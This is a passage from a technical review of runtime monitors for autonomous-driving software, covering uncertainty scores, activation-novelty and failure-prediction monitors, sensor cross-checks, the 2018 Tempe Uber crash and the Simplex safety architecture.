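The network in these tests takes up 4.7 megabytes, so even fifty copies run quickly, but larger networks take longer. *GroupEnsemble* (2026), which proposes a faster method for object detectors, notes that computing time grows in proportion to the number of passes and is often too long for driving.

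An ensemble also can't reveal an error that all its members share. *Uncertainty Quantification for AI-Driven Crash Simulation Surrogates* (2026) describes an ensemble of ten networks trained to predict how a bumper beam deforms in a crash. The ensemble was more accurate than a network with dropout (2.9% error against 4.5%), but its uncertainty band contained the true value at only 42% of time steps because all ten networks made nearly the same small error. The dropout network's band always contained the true value, though in only five test simulations. The ensemble had given better warnings in the lane-keeping tests, so neither method is reliably better.

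### Novelty of internal activations

The density and distance scores that work on images also work on a network's internal numbers, or activations. The simplest version is a range box. Engineers run the training data through the network and record the lowest and highest value of each activation. In the car, the monitor raises an alarm when an activation falls outside its range, for example when one that stayed between 0 and 3.1 in training reaches 4.6.

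This check takes almost no computing time, but it misses odd combinations of ordinary values, such as the bright but flat image in the earlier example. It can also raise many false alarms when it monitors many activations. If each of 512 activations has a 0.1% chance of leaving its range on a normal frame, independently of the others, then about 40% of normal frames will trigger an alarm. To reduce false alarms, the builder has to widen the ranges or require several activations to leave them at once, and either change makes the monitor less sensitive.

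A Gaussian mixture handles combinations better. Advani and colleagues compressed the internal features of two driving networks to 128 numbers per frame and fitted a mixture of 32 or 64 Gaussians to the training frames. A new frame's novelty score is −ln p, where p is its density under the mixture. For LaneSegNet, which maps the lanes, the score on bird's-eye-view features predicted bad maps with an AUROC of 0.729.

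For the planner VAD, the same method was almost useless, with an AUROC of 0.500 on camera features and 0.526 on bird's-eye-view features. VAD's planning errors seem to have little to do with how unusual a scene is.

### REDOUBT: novelty and risk together

*REDOUBT* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) combines a novelty score with a prediction of where the plan will lead. It attaches to planners that receive a list of objects and a map instead of camera images, so it also misses any objects left out of that list.

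The novelty half uses flow matching. A network learns to move points gradually from a simple distribution, here a Gaussian mixture, to the planner's internal features for familiar scenes. For a new scene, the monitor runs this movement backwards and computes how probable the starting point was, correcting for how much the movement stretched or squeezed the space.

The risk half is a network that predicts collisions and departures from the drivable area. Real examples of both are rare, so the researchers compute substitute labels from geometry. They cover the car with circles of radius R and measure the distance d from each circle's centre to the nearest obstacle or road edge along the planned path. When d is smaller than R, the path gets a penalty:

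- Obstacles: e^(R − d) − 1
- Road edges: R − d

When R is 1 metre and d is 0.5, the penalties are 0.65 and 0.5. The obstacle penalty grows faster as the overlap deepens. In training, a path counts as a violation if its average penalty exceeds a limit. In the car, both halves also use the planner's confidence in its candidate paths as an input.

Wang and colleagues tested REDOUBT with four planners on nuPlan, a large collection of recorded driving with 73 types of scenario. They trained the planners on the more common half of the types, which make up 95% of the data, and treated the rest as unfamiliar. In simulations where other traffic reacted to the car, the novelty score separated unfamiliar from familiar scenarios with an average AUROC of 0.82, compared with 0.76 for the best older method and 0.58 for entropy. But at a threshold that accepted 95% of familiar scenarios as familiar, REDOUBT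 also accepted 61% of the unfamiliar ones.

The risk half of the system had an AUROC of 0.76 for predicting at-fault collisions and 0.79 for predicting departures from the drivable area, compared with 0.66 and 0.67 for a score based only on the planner's confidence. The whole system added 3 to 11 milliseconds per plan.

REDOUBT's most prominent result is that it catches 90.5% of unsafe scenarios, but it counts every unfamiliar scenario as unsafe, including those in which the car drove without any violation. Wang and colleagues argue, reasonably, that a confident plan in a scene the planner never learned is hazardous even if nothing goes wrong that time. However, they give no false-alarm rate for the combined system, which makes the 90.5% hard to interpret because a monitor that raised an alarm in every scenario would catch 100%.

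### Learning from past errors

A supervised predictor learns from examples of the driving network's mistakes. Hecker, Dai and Van Gool (2018), in *Failure Prediction for Autonomous Driving*, built an early one from about 150,000 driving sequences recorded in Switzerland. They used a third of the data to train the driving network, a third to train the failure predictor, and a third to test both. The predictor needs separate training data because a network does unusually well on the data it was trained on, which would leave the predictor too few mistakes to learn from.

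The researchers defined a failure as the network's steering or speed differing from the human driver's by more than a set limit at any point in the next two seconds. They then assumed a human would take over for the riskiest quarter of the driving. Compared with handovers at regular intervals, this improved safety by 154% with a loose limit of 10 degrees or 5 km/h, but by only 19% with a strict limit of 5 degrees or 2 km/h. The predictor also did better than a dropout score.

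Some of these failures weren't really mistakes. At a junction, the driving network's output could differ from the human's choice just because the network wasn't given the route.

### RiskMonitor

Xiong, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, trained a predictor for one specific failure, a planned path that leads to a collision. Their RiskMonitor reads a planner's tokens. These are lists of 256 or 512 numbers in which the planner represents its own intended movement and that of each road user, just before it converts them into paths. They built it as follows:

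1. They ran a finished planner on recorded drives and saved its tokens, without changing the planner.
2. They labelled a frame as a collision if the planned path came within a metre of another road user's actual position in the next three seconds. This applied to about 8% of frames.
3. They trained a small network to compare the planning token with the road users' tokens and output a probability of collision.
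4. Because collisions were rare, they trained four copies, each on all the collision frames and a quarter of the others, and averaged the results.

A second version also receives the planner's predicted paths, given as the distances between the car and each road user at six future moments. It scores each road user separately and adds only the highest score to the total, since a collision with any one of them is a failure. The comparison below includes a simple rule that checks whether the predicted paths come too close to the car's planned path. All figures are AUROCs on held-out drives.

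| Planner | Simple rule | Tokens only | Tokens and predicted paths |
|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD | 0.79 | 0.82 | 0.90 |
| VAD | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.91 |
| GenAD | 0.77 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| SparseDrive | 0.78 | 0.88 | 0.91 |

General uncertainty scores did poorly here. Dropout reached 0.64 on UniAD, and the spread of an ensemble's planned endpoints reached 0.60 on UniAD and 0.63 on VAD. A wide spread shows that the planner could have chosen a different path, which is often harmless.

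Xiong and colleagues also counted alarms over time, which is closer to how a passenger would experience them. The better version warned of 34% to 54% of collision episodes, depending on the planner, at one false alarm every two minutes, and 71% to 84% at one every 30 seconds. Both false-alarm rates are too high for a car in service. The test drives total only 50 minutes, which is too short to measure the monitor's performance at one false alarm per hour.

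The definition of "collision" is also loose. It includes near misses, and the other road users are recorded, so they can't react to the car's new path. Under this definition, the four planners entered a new "collision" every 26 to 45 seconds.

The researchers therefore tried the monitor in a simulator that renders new camera images as the car moves. Each alarm braked UniAD to a standstill. The average collision rate fell from 63.9% to 26.5% with tokens only and to 23.7% with predicted paths. The simple rule reduced it to 33.3%. When vehicles approached head-on, the collision rate was lower with tokens only (43.6%) than with predicted paths (55.6%). Every scenario in this simulator is dangerous, so the test doesn't show how often the car would brake unnecessarily on an ordinary street.

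RiskMonitor can sometimes warn about an object that the planner has missed. Such objects accounted for 11% to 21% of the collisions. With the threshold set to give false alarms on 10% of safe frames, the better version caught 75% of these collisions on VAD, about the same share as for detected objects. On UniAD it caught only 17.5%, compared with 79% for detected objects. UniAD passes only the objects it tracks to its later stages, so the monitor gets little information about an object when tracking fails.

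### Labels, computing time and access

The methods place different demands on the builder:

| Method | Failure labels for training | Extra computing in the car | Access to the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax entropy | None | Almost none | Output probabilities |
| Dropout | None | One pass per sample, through all or part of the network | Dropout layers that stay on |
| Ensemble | None | One full or partial network per member | Training data and the ability to retrain |
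| Range box or Gaussian mixture | None | Small | Internal activations, and training data to fit the ranges or clouds |
| Supervised predictor | Many labelled failures | Usually small | Outputs, internal activations or both |

Methods that train without failure labels still need some for testing, to measure how many failures they miss. For a supervised predictor, collecting labels is the main effort. Hecker's team could derive them from the human driver's actions, but RiskMonitor's labels required the true positions of all nearby objects.

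Attaching RiskMonitor to a new planner can also be difficult, because an engineer has to find the right tokens in the planner's code and work out how it expresses distances and times. A carmaker that buys a planner from a supplier may not have the access to do this.

### The 2026 audit

Adding predicted paths, which are part of the planner's output, improved RiskMonitor a great deal. Xiong and colleagues don't establish whether a monitor that has those paths still needs the tokens, because every trained version they report that uses the paths also reads the tokens.

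In September 2026, Advani and colleagues tested on LaneSegNet and VAD whether access to a model's internals helps predict its failures. They trained small networks, known as probes, to predict failures from internal features, and trained similar networks on outputs alone and on both. For VAD, they added the driving command and the car's own state to the outputs. In this comparison, they counted a failure when lanes were more than half a metre off on average, or when the planned path was more than two metres from the human driver's on average.

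| What the monitor reads | LaneSegNet AUROC | VAD AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Internal features | 0.780 | 0.868 |
| Outputs | 0.825 | 0.924 |
| Both | 0.811 | 0.917 |

The outputs predicted failures better than the internal features in both cases, although the internal features also predicted them well.

For LaneSegNet, the output monitor uses 167 numbers that describe the predicted lanes, such as their length, curvature, smoothness and confidence, and how close they come to duplicating each other. Errors are often visible in the map itself. If two predicted lanes lie almost on top of each other, or a lane's width keeps changing, a monitor can detect a problem without looking inside the network.

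Adding the internal features to this monitor changed the AUROC by −0.014, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.035 to +0.008. The interval includes zero, so the data don't show whether the features help or hurt, but they make a large gain unlikely. Five repeats with different random starting points gave an average change of +0.006, and combining the two monitors' final scores gave a change of +0.007. Both results were also inconclusive. When the monitor with combined scores rejected the riskiest 20% of frames, the failure rate among the rest was 32.78%, compared with 32.86% for the monitor that used outputs alone.

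For VAD, the researchers ran the rejection test with a broader endpoint, which also counted predicted collisions that the human driver's path avoided. By this measure, 31.4% of 5,119 frames were failures. After each monitor rejected the riskiest 20%, these failure rates remained:

- Internal features: 20.0%
- Outputs: 17.1%
- Both: 17.6%

A perfect monitor would still have left failures in 14.2% of the remaining plans, because there were more failures than frames it could reject. The output monitor came fairly close to this, and about 89% of the frames it rejected were real failures. However, a car that handed over to its fallback in one frame out of five could hardly drive, and a sixth of the remaining plans would still count as failures.

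A different comparison could easily have reversed the result. With the broader endpoint, the internal features had an AUROC of 0.844. The monitor that used the car's state and driving command had 0.753, the one that used the planned path and command had 0.815, and the one that used the state, command and path together had 0.900. Internal access would have appeared better if the internal features had been compared with only one of the two weaker monitors.

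### How the endpoint changes the result

The VAD comparison is partly circular because the endpoint measures how far the planned path is from the human's, and the output monitor uses that same planned path as input. Speed alone may explain some of the monitor's success, since it could score well just by flagging fast driving. If a car at 20 metres per second plans to drive 10% too fast, its path over the next three seconds will be off by 3.5 metres on average, which counts as a failure. At 3 metres per second, the same 10% error puts the path off by only about half a metre, too little to count. Consistent with this, 79% of the paths were more than a metre off along the road after three seconds, but only 32% were more than a metre off to the side.

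Advani and colleagues repeated the comparison with other endpoints:

| What counts as a failure | Internal features | Outputs | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 1 m off to the side | 0.875 | 0.909 | 0.903 |
| Final heading more than 10° off | 0.910 | 0.922 | 0.925 |
| Less than 1 m from another road user | 0.705 | 0.703 | not reported |
| Contact with the road boundary | 0.780 | 0.818 | 0.802 |

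None of the combined monitors was measurably better than the output monitor alone. The last two endpoints are a stricter test, because their labels depend on the positions of other road users and road edges, which the output monitor doesn't receive.

The monitors' high scores on heading errors mostly reflect how well they recognise turns. Heading errors are common in turns and rare on straight roads, so the driving command alone (left, right or straight on) predicts them with an AUROC of 0.795. Suppose a car makes 100 turns, 40 of them with a heading error, and drives 900 straight stretches, 9 of them with an error. A monitor that gives every turn the same high score and every straight stretch the same low one would have an AUROC of 0.88, counting ties as half, even though it can't distinguish turns with errors from turns without them. On strongly curved paths alone, all the researchers'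 monitors were near chance at predicting heading errors, and the best AUROC for sideways errors was about 0.70.

Clearance to other road users is the endpoint closest to a real collision, and both monitors scored only about 0.70 on it. On the same planner and set of recordings, also with a one-metre limit, RiskMonitor scored 0.85 with tokens only and 0.91 with predicted paths. The training methods differ, and so do the labels, with the audit's marking 12.8% of frames as failures and RiskMonitor's marking 7.7%. Still, a monitor of VAD can probably score above 0.70. The audit's output monitor also lacked the predicted paths of other road users, the most obvious information for this endpoint.

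### A test for internal access

Advani and colleagues propose that anyone who recommends an internal monitor should show that internal access improves a strong monitor without it. In practice the test goes like this:

1. Choose the failure endpoint and keep whole drives together when splitting the data, because neighbouring frames are nearly identical.
2. Build the best possible monitor from the outputs and the car's own state.
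3. Add the internal features, with the same type of classifier, the same training and the same test frames.
4. Measure the difference and its confidence interval.
5. Repeat this with other endpoints, including some that depend on information hidden from the first monitor, and check turns and straight driving separately.

REDOUBT passes only a weak form of this test. Its internal novelty score outperformed the planner's confidence in its candidate paths, but that confidence is a poor monitor. RiskMonitor lacks a comparison with a trained monitor that reads the predicted paths without the tokens.

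The audit covers only two models, and its probes are small. A larger network might find useful patterns in the internal features that these probes missed. The LaneSegNet endpoint measures only matched lanes, so it ignores lanes that the network failed to draw or invented. The VAD tests use recorded drives, in which the model's plan doesn't affect the car's motion, so a small early error can't grow over several seconds as it could in a real car.

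The audit also leaves open what happens when conditions differ strongly from the training data. Internal features might be more useful there, for example when the planner outputs a smooth, plausible path on a road it has misread. For ordinary driving, though, the results favour building the output monitor first. It needs no access to the planner's code, and its inputs keep the same format when the manufacturer retrains the planner, whereas the meaning of the internal features can change completely.

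## Comparing sensors, models and successive frames

A disagreement check compares two or more sources that should agree, such as a camera and a lidar, two networks that process the same image, or one frame and the next. If the lidar detects a pedestrian in a lane where the camera detects none, at least one of them is wrong. A monitor can raise an alarm without training on labelled failures, and even when both sources report high confidence. However, it misses mistakes that both sources make, and it has to distinguish real errors from harmless differences in what each sensor can detect.

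### Matching two object lists

Most checks between sensors compare lists of detected objects instead of raw data. Aslam, Buragohain and colleagues (2024), in *A Method for the Runtime Validation of AI-based Environment Perception*, describe such a check for a camera and a lidar. Antonante, Nilsen and Carlone (2022), in *Monitoring of Perception Systems*, use a similar one that also covers radar. Put together, the steps are:

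1. Express both lists in the same coordinates, for example in metres from the car's rear axle.
2. Keep only the objects that matter. Aslam's team computes a zone around the car from its speed and steering angle. Antonante's team keeps objects that are within 5 metres of a drivable lane and inside both sensors' fields of view.
3. Allow for sensors that deliver data at different times. In Aslam's version, each object has a time limit, and an object that reaches it without a match counts as a disagreement.
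4. Pair up the objects so that the total distance between partners is as small as possible.
5. Compare the number of objects, their positions and their classes, and raise an alarm if any of these differ by more than a set tolerance.

Suppose the camera sees 25 degrees to either side, like the one on Antonante's simulated car, and the two lists look like this:

| Object | Camera | Lidar |
|---|---|---|
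| Pedestrian | 30.0 m ahead | 30.6 m ahead |
| Van | 48.0 m ahead | 51.5 m ahead |
| Cyclist | not detected | 10 m ahead, 6 m to the right |

With a tolerance of 2.5 metres, the pedestrian matches and the van doesn't. The cyclist is 31 degrees to the side, outside the camera's field of view, so step 2 removes the cyclist before the comparison. If the cyclist were only 2 metres to the right, the missing detection would count as a disagreement. Even then, the camera might be working correctly, because a lidar on the roof can see over a parked car that blocks the camera's view. A well-designed monitor therefore also checks whether another object lies between the sensor and the missing one.

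Aslam and colleagues tested their monitor on a stationary one-eighth-scale model car. The monitor gave the right answer in all three scenes: a wooden dummy outside the zone, the dummy inside it, and a traffic light. Each scene contained only one motionless object, so these tests can't show how often the monitor would raise false alarms in traffic.

### Choosing a tolerance

Two working sensors never agree exactly, so a check that compares them needs a tolerance. If a camera image and a lidar scan are taken 50 milliseconds apart and an oncoming car is closing at 30 metres per second, the distance to the car changes by 1.5 metres between them. A tolerance of 1 metre would cause an alarm for nearly every oncoming car. A tolerance of 2.5 metres avoids this, but it also allows one sensor to place a pedestrian on the pavement while the other places the same pedestrian 2.4 metres away, in the lane.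 The builder can reduce this problem by correcting positions for movement between the two readings, or by using a tighter tolerance sideways than along the road.

Speed needs a separate tolerance. *Fault-Tolerant Perception for Automated Driving* (2021) describes a lightweight perception monitor that checks for speed errors of about 3 metres per second, roughly the difference between a standing and a moving pedestrian. The paper uses comparison with a second sensor to find missed and invented objects, because a plausibility check on a single list of objects can't reveal them reliably.

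A wide tolerance can also hide a calibration fault. Possenti and colleagues point out that a miscalibrated sensor can look healthy by itself while it shifts the position of every object it reports. If a knock turns a camera by 2 degrees, the reported position of an object shifts by 1.7 metres at a distance of 50 metres and by 3.5 metres at 100 metres. A monitor with a tolerance of 2.5 metres raises no alarm for anything closer than about 70 metres. But the errors are all in the same direction, so a monitor that averages the differences over many objects can find the fault much earlier.

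### Rules over time

A monitor can also compare a sensor's current output with its output a moment earlier, since a real car doesn't vanish for a tenth of a second. Kang, Raghavan and colleagues (2020), in *Model Assertions for Monitoring and Improving ML Models*, turned such common-sense rules into model assertions. A model assertion is a function that takes a model's inputs and outputs and returns a severity score, which is zero when no problem is detected. Each assertion they wrote took at most 60 lines of code.

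The researchers tried the rules on traffic-camera video and recorded drives. They then picked 50 alarms from each rule at random and checked by hand whether the model had really made an error:

| Rule | Alarms with a real model error |
|---|---|
| A vehicle should not disappear and reappear | 96% |
| A vehicle should not appear only briefly | 88% |
| Three vehicles should not overlap heavily | 100% |
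| Camera and lidar detections should agree | 98% |

For the first two rules, the other alarms came from mistakes in matching vehicles from one frame to the next. The rules also caught errors that an uncertainty score would miss, including some with confidence around the 94th percentile of all detections. Kang and colleagues did not measure how many errors the rules missed, so these figures show only that an alarm is usually right.

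The paper's sample code for checking that camera and lidar agree counts lidar detections with no camera match but not camera detections with no lidar match, so an object that only the camera detects causes no alarm. Rules about disappearing objects need frequent frames, so the researchers couldn't use theirs on the recorded drives, which had only two frames per second.

Temporal logic is a formal language for rules of this kind, with precise meanings for words such as "always", "previous" and "within one second". *PerceMon* (Balakrishnan, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2021) presents a tool that checks such rules while the system runs. One rule requires that any object detected with a confidence above 0.8, and well inside the edges of the image, was also in the previous frame with a confidence above 0.7. The condition about edges prevents alarms for objects just entering the view.

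Suppose a detector reports a pedestrian with a confidence of 0.92, misses her in the next frame, and reports her again at 0.90 in the third. The rule raises no alarm in the second frame, because there is no object to check. It raises an alarm in the third frame, because she was missing from the second. If the detector never reports her again, the rule never raises an alarm, so a builder needs a second rule to catch lost objects. The rule also raises a false alarm when someone steps out from behind a parked van in the middle of the image.

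These checks are fast. In a simulator, PerceMon took about half a millisecond per frame with ten objects in view, but this was nearly 80 times as long as with two. Balakrishnan and colleagues measured only computing time, not how many detection errors the rules found.

*Formalizing and Evaluating Requirements of Perception Systems for Automated Vehicles* (Hekmatnejad, Hoxha and colleagues, 2022) extends the language to shapes and regions, so a rule can require, for example, that every three-dimensional box contain at least one lidar point. The paper's tool works on recorded data, so it helps with testing more than with live monitoring. One rule in the paper requires the system to give each new object a class within a second and then keep it. In a sequence from KITTI, a public driving dataset, a detector broke this rule by reclassifying a cyclist as a pedestrian within three frames. If the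 rule is too strict for a real detector, engineers can instead require the right class in four frames out of five.

### The Tempe crash

An unstable class can have serious consequences when later stages depend on it. On 18 March 2018, an Uber test vehicle in Tempe, Arizona, killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road at night, away from any crosswalk. The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed what the software recorded:

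| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (from radar) | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object (from lidar) | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown | Alternates between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the lane to the left |
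| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

The sensors detected her in time, and the system reported no sensor failure. But whenever the software reclassified her, it stopped using her earlier positions to predict her path. It treated unknown objects as stationary and expected vehicles and bicycles to follow their lane. It did not predict that she would cross in front of the car until 1.2 seconds before impact.

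By then, the car could no longer avoid her within the software's braking limits. The software also delayed any braking by one second, because Uber was worried about false alarms. The operator, whose phone was streaming a television show, took the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit the woman at 39 mph.

A rule against class changes would have raised an alarm at least 3.8 seconds before impact, when the car was about 72 metres away. At 45 mph, the car needed about 42 metres to stop under the software's limits on how hard and how suddenly it could brake. So there was time to act, but only if the software responded to the alarm by braking or slowing down. The monitor would also have had to link the detections by position, because the software had dropped the tracking history.

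Classifying her consistently might not have been enough to prevent her death. According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, the design did not consider pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk, and the software never classified her as a pedestrian. If it had consistently classified her as a vehicle, it would have satisfied the rule but might still have predicted that she would follow the left lane, as it did 3.9 seconds before impact.

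After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when its class changes. In Uber's later simulation using the recorded sensor data, a newer version recognised a pedestrian 88 metres away and began braking more than four seconds before the original time of impact. That version included many other changes, so the result doesn't show how much keeping the earlier positions contributed.

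### Finding which component failed

When a camera and a lidar disagree, the comparison alone can't show which one is wrong. A third source can settle this if only one of the three is wrong. With a camera, a lidar and a radar, each possible culprit produces its own pattern of results:

| Wrong source | Camera and lidar | Camera and radar | Lidar and radar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | disagree | disagree | agree |
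| Lidar | disagree | agree | disagree |
| Radar | agree | disagree | disagree |

Antonante and colleagues generalise this with a theorem from research on multiprocessor computers. A monitor that compares N sources in pairs is guaranteed to identify every wrong source only if at most (N − 1)/2 of the sources are wrong. The limit is therefore zero wrong sources out of two, one out of three and two out of five. The theorem requires enough comparisons between the sources, and it assumes that a comparison always fails when exactly one of its two sources is wrong.

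Real systems have more parts than this, so the researchers draw a diagnostic graph of every way a module or its output can fail. For example, the camera's detector may receive an unfamiliar image, and its output may then be missing an object. The graph links each test to the failures it can reveal and each module to its output. The monitor runs all the tests, then infers which failures best explain the results.

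One method looks for the smallest set of failures that could explain every failed test. Another uses probabilities, because a test can miss a failure or raise a false alarm. If d is the chance that a test detects a given failure and a is the chance of a false alarm for each source that is working, then:

P(test passes) = (1 − d) for each wrong source × (1 − a) for each working source

Suppose d is 0.9, a is 0.02, the camera is wrong in 5% of frames, and the lidar and radar are each wrong in 1%. If the camera disagrees with both other sensors while those two agree, the probability that only the camera is wrong is 96%. If the camera disagrees with the lidar but every other comparison passes, the most likely explanation is a false alarm, with probability 87%. A single failed test is weak evidence here because all three sensors usually work, and a real camera error would normally make two tests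 fail.

### Results in a driving simulator

Antonante and colleagues tested their monitors on Apollo, the open-source driving software from the Chinese company Baidu. The simulated scenes included an overturned truck, a pedestrian hidden behind a parked vehicle, and two turkeys in the road. The monitors ran 18 tests every 0.3 seconds to compare the object lists from the camera, lidar, radar and sensor fusion.

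The accuracy figures below count every possible failure separately, and a monitor is right if it correctly marks that failure as present or absent.

| Method | Outputs | Modules | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blame both sources in every failed test | 89.1% | 72.1% | 84.9% |
| Blame the source that engineers trust less | 94.7% | 85.6% | 92.4% |
| Smallest set of failures | 93.7% | 83.2% | 91.1% |
| Probabilities | 96.7% | 83.0% | 93.3% |

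The probabilistic method was the most accurate overall, but only by about one percentage point over a simple ranking in which engineers trusted radar most and the camera least. Accuracy also makes every method look better than it is if most failures are absent most of the time. About 85% of the failures that the probabilistic method reported were real, but it found only 67% of those that occurred.

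On the simpler question of whether anything was wrong, the probabilistic method was right 76.7% of the time, compared with 89.1% for a monitor that raised an alarm whenever any test failed. This fits the worked example above, in which the method dismissed a single failed test as a false alarm. Antonante and colleagues therefore recommend using a simple rule to raise the alarm and the graph to find the cause. The graph is fast enough to run alongside the rule, taking 0.8 milliseconds per diagnosis.

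The test set had only 165 samples, and the paper doesn't mention keeping whole runs together when dividing the data.

Another scene, absent from the monitor's training data, shows how a difference in field of view can hide an error. The radar detected a deer crossing the road, but the camera did not. The monitor raised an alarm 7.19 seconds before the collision, when the car needed only 1.4 seconds to stop. As the car approached, the deer left the radar's field of view and entered the lidar's, but the lidar missed it too. The alarm stopped because two sensors now agreed that the road was empty. It resumed when the radar detected the deer again.

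The researchers suggest that the monitor should keep tracking the deer, since an object that leaves one sensor's view is probably still there. In ten more runs in different light and weather, the first alarm came an average of 7.5 seconds before the collision, and there were no false alarms.

### When both sources make the same mistake

The case for two sensors often rests on multiplying their error rates. If a camera and a lidar each miss 1 object in 1,000, and their misses are independent, they both miss the same object in 1 case in a million. A common-cause failure breaks this calculation. If a share s of each sensor's misses comes from a cause that affects both, and p is each sensor's miss rate, then:

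P(both miss) = s · p + ((1 − s) · p)²

With p at 0.001 and s at 5%, the first term is 50 in a million and the second is 0.9 in a million. Both sensors therefore miss about 51 objects in a million, 51 times as many as the simple multiplication suggests. A third sensor with the same weakness barely helps:

| Share of misses with a common cause | Two sensors, misses per million | Three sensors, misses per million |
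|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 0.001 |
| 1% | 11 | 10 |
| 5% | 51 | 50 |
| 20% | 201 | 200 |

Errors with a common cause can also lead to a wrong diagnosis. If heavy rain makes the lidar and the radar miss the same pedestrian, they agree with each other and the camera disagrees with both. A camera error would produce the same pattern, so a majority vote would discard the only correct detection. The probability formula in the previous example has the same weakness. Under the formula, a second wrong source makes the test more likely to fail, but two identical errors actually make it pass.

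Two networks that read the same sensor are especially likely to fail together. *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help* (2021) found that the errors of simple image networks were not nearly independent enough for this kind of multiplication. One reason, according to Antonante and colleagues, is that classifiers trained on similar data can give an object the same wrong label. Deep ensembles, which the previous section covered as uncertainty scores, have the same problem.

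Few studies have measured how often cameras, lidars and radars miss the same objects. *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help* did not measure this, but it warns that using different sensors does not guarantee independence. Possenti and colleagues add that software can delay or freeze sensor data before it is combined. Two sensors may also share a part without anyone noticing. In Aslam's model car, both detectors used the same type of network, and the distances to objects came from the lidar camera's data.

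Castelino, Rothemann and colleagues, in *Connected Vehicle Perception Monitoring*, propose comparing a car's object list with lists from nearby vehicles and roadside sensors. These sources would have their own sensors, computers and viewpoints. For example, a camera across the junction could detect a person hidden from the car. The proposal is still a concept, and it depends on other equipped vehicles being nearby and on their messages arriving in time.

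### Separate perception channels in industry

*Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (2020) distinguishes overlapping sensors from independent channels. A car that merges its camera, radar and lidar data into one picture and needs all three to drive has overlapping sensors but only one channel. With two independent channels, the car can drive safely on either one alone. Mobileye, which supplies driving systems to carmakers, follows this approach with one channel that uses only cameras and another that uses radar and lidar.

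Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, describes a collision-avoidance system that runs alongside its main driving software and has its own perception algorithms. Separate algorithms can protect against a mistake by one network, but not against a blocked sensor that both programs rely on.

Mobileye's *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017) explains why a manufacturer would want independent sensing systems. The company's target was one accident caused by a sensing error per billion hours of driving, which no test fleet could confirm directly. If a car has three sensing systems and follows the majority, a dangerous miss requires at least two of them to miss at once. There are three possible pairs, so if the systems are independent and each has a miss rate of p per hour, the combined rate is about 3p². That rate reaches one in a billion if each system misses once in about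 55,000 hours, which is feasible to test.

The paper allows for some dependence by assuming that a pair fails together at most c times as often as independent systems would, but c is hard to find. If 5% of one system's misses share a cause with the other's, the pair fails together about once in 1.1 million hours, roughly 900 times the target rate. A test of 55,000 hours would probably not include any such failure. So that test is enough only if the systems are nearly independent, and it is too short to check whether they are.

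Mobileye justifies the assumption by arguing that the same weather affects sensors differently. In fog, a camera might miss an object, while a lidar might report one that isn't there because its light bounces off droplets. The argument is plausible for fog, but it doesn't cover objects that are hard for every sensor to detect, such as the deer in Antonante's simulation, which both the camera and the lidar missed.

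### Tesla's objection to conflicting sensors

Tesla takes the opposite view. In August 2025, Elon Musk argued that lidar and radar make a car less safe because, when they contradict the cameras, the car can't know which to believe. He has a point when there are only two sources, since their disagreement doesn't show which one is wrong. The car still needs a rule for what to do, and each rule has a different cost. The table assumes independent sources that each miss 1 real object in 1,000 and report a false one in 1 of every 1,000 checks of an empty road:

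| The car brakes when an object appears in | Missed objects per million | False objects per million |
|---|---|---|
| One source, with no other on board | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Either of two sources | 1 | about 2,000 |
| Both of two sources | about 2,000 | 1 |
| At least two of three sources | 3 | 3 |

Braking when either source indicates an obstacle nearly eliminates misses but doubles false braking, which is the problem behind Musk's complaint. Braking only when both sources agree doubles the misses, so two sensors with a badly chosen rule can be less safe than one. A third source largely removes this trade-off if the errors are close to independent.

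Removing the second sensor removes the ambiguity, but the camera still makes errors and the car has less evidence of them, including in conditions like those in the NHTSA visibility investigation. But extra sensors help only if the software uses their data. Uber's test vehicle had cameras, radar and lidar, and it first detected the woman in Tempe 5.6 seconds before hitting her.

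## Checking a planned path before the vehicle follows it

A monitor can also check the planned path before the car follows it. Usually, a complex planner proposes a path, and a simpler checker either accepts it or rejects it and hands control to a backup. Checking a path is easier than finding a good one, so engineers can test the checker much more thoroughly than the planner.

### The Simplex architecture

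This pairing is older than driverless cars. *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) describes Simplex, a design for replacing software in factories and defence systems while they are running. Many such systems ran several copies of a program and followed the majority, which made upgrades difficult. A new version had no effect until most of the copies ran it, and by then any bug in it could affect the whole system.

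*The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) describes the three parts of the design:

- A high-performance controller does the normal work but has no guarantee of safety.
- A safe controller is simple and can handle dangerous situations.
- A monitor decides which of the two is in charge.

*Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) explains the idea using sorting as an example. Suppose engineers have a fast program they can't verify and a slow one they have proved correct. A checker reads the fast program's result once to confirm that the items are in order, and a protected list prevents the fast program from adding, changing or deleting items. If the result is wrong or late, the slow program does the sorting, so the final answer is always correct, however bad the fast program is.

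Driving is harder to check because there is often no single correct steering command. Simplex therefore checks where a command would lead, and rejects it if the safe controller might not be able to recover from there. Sha gives the Boeing 777 as a real example of this. Its normal flight controller is sophisticated, and its secondary controller uses control laws from the older 747. The normal controller should keep the aircraft within conditions that the secondary one can handle.

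The checker has to act while there is still time to recover. A car travelling at 25 m/s that brakes at 8 m/s² needs 39 metres to stop. If it is 30 metres from a wall, it hasn't hit anything, but a collision is already unavoidable. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) therefore distinguishes states that break no safety rule now from states in which the controller can keep obeying the rules. The paper also describes a May 2016 flight in which an F-16 student pilot lost consciousness in a turn and the aircraft dived. An automatic system detected the coming collision, levelled the wings and pulled up, recovering the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

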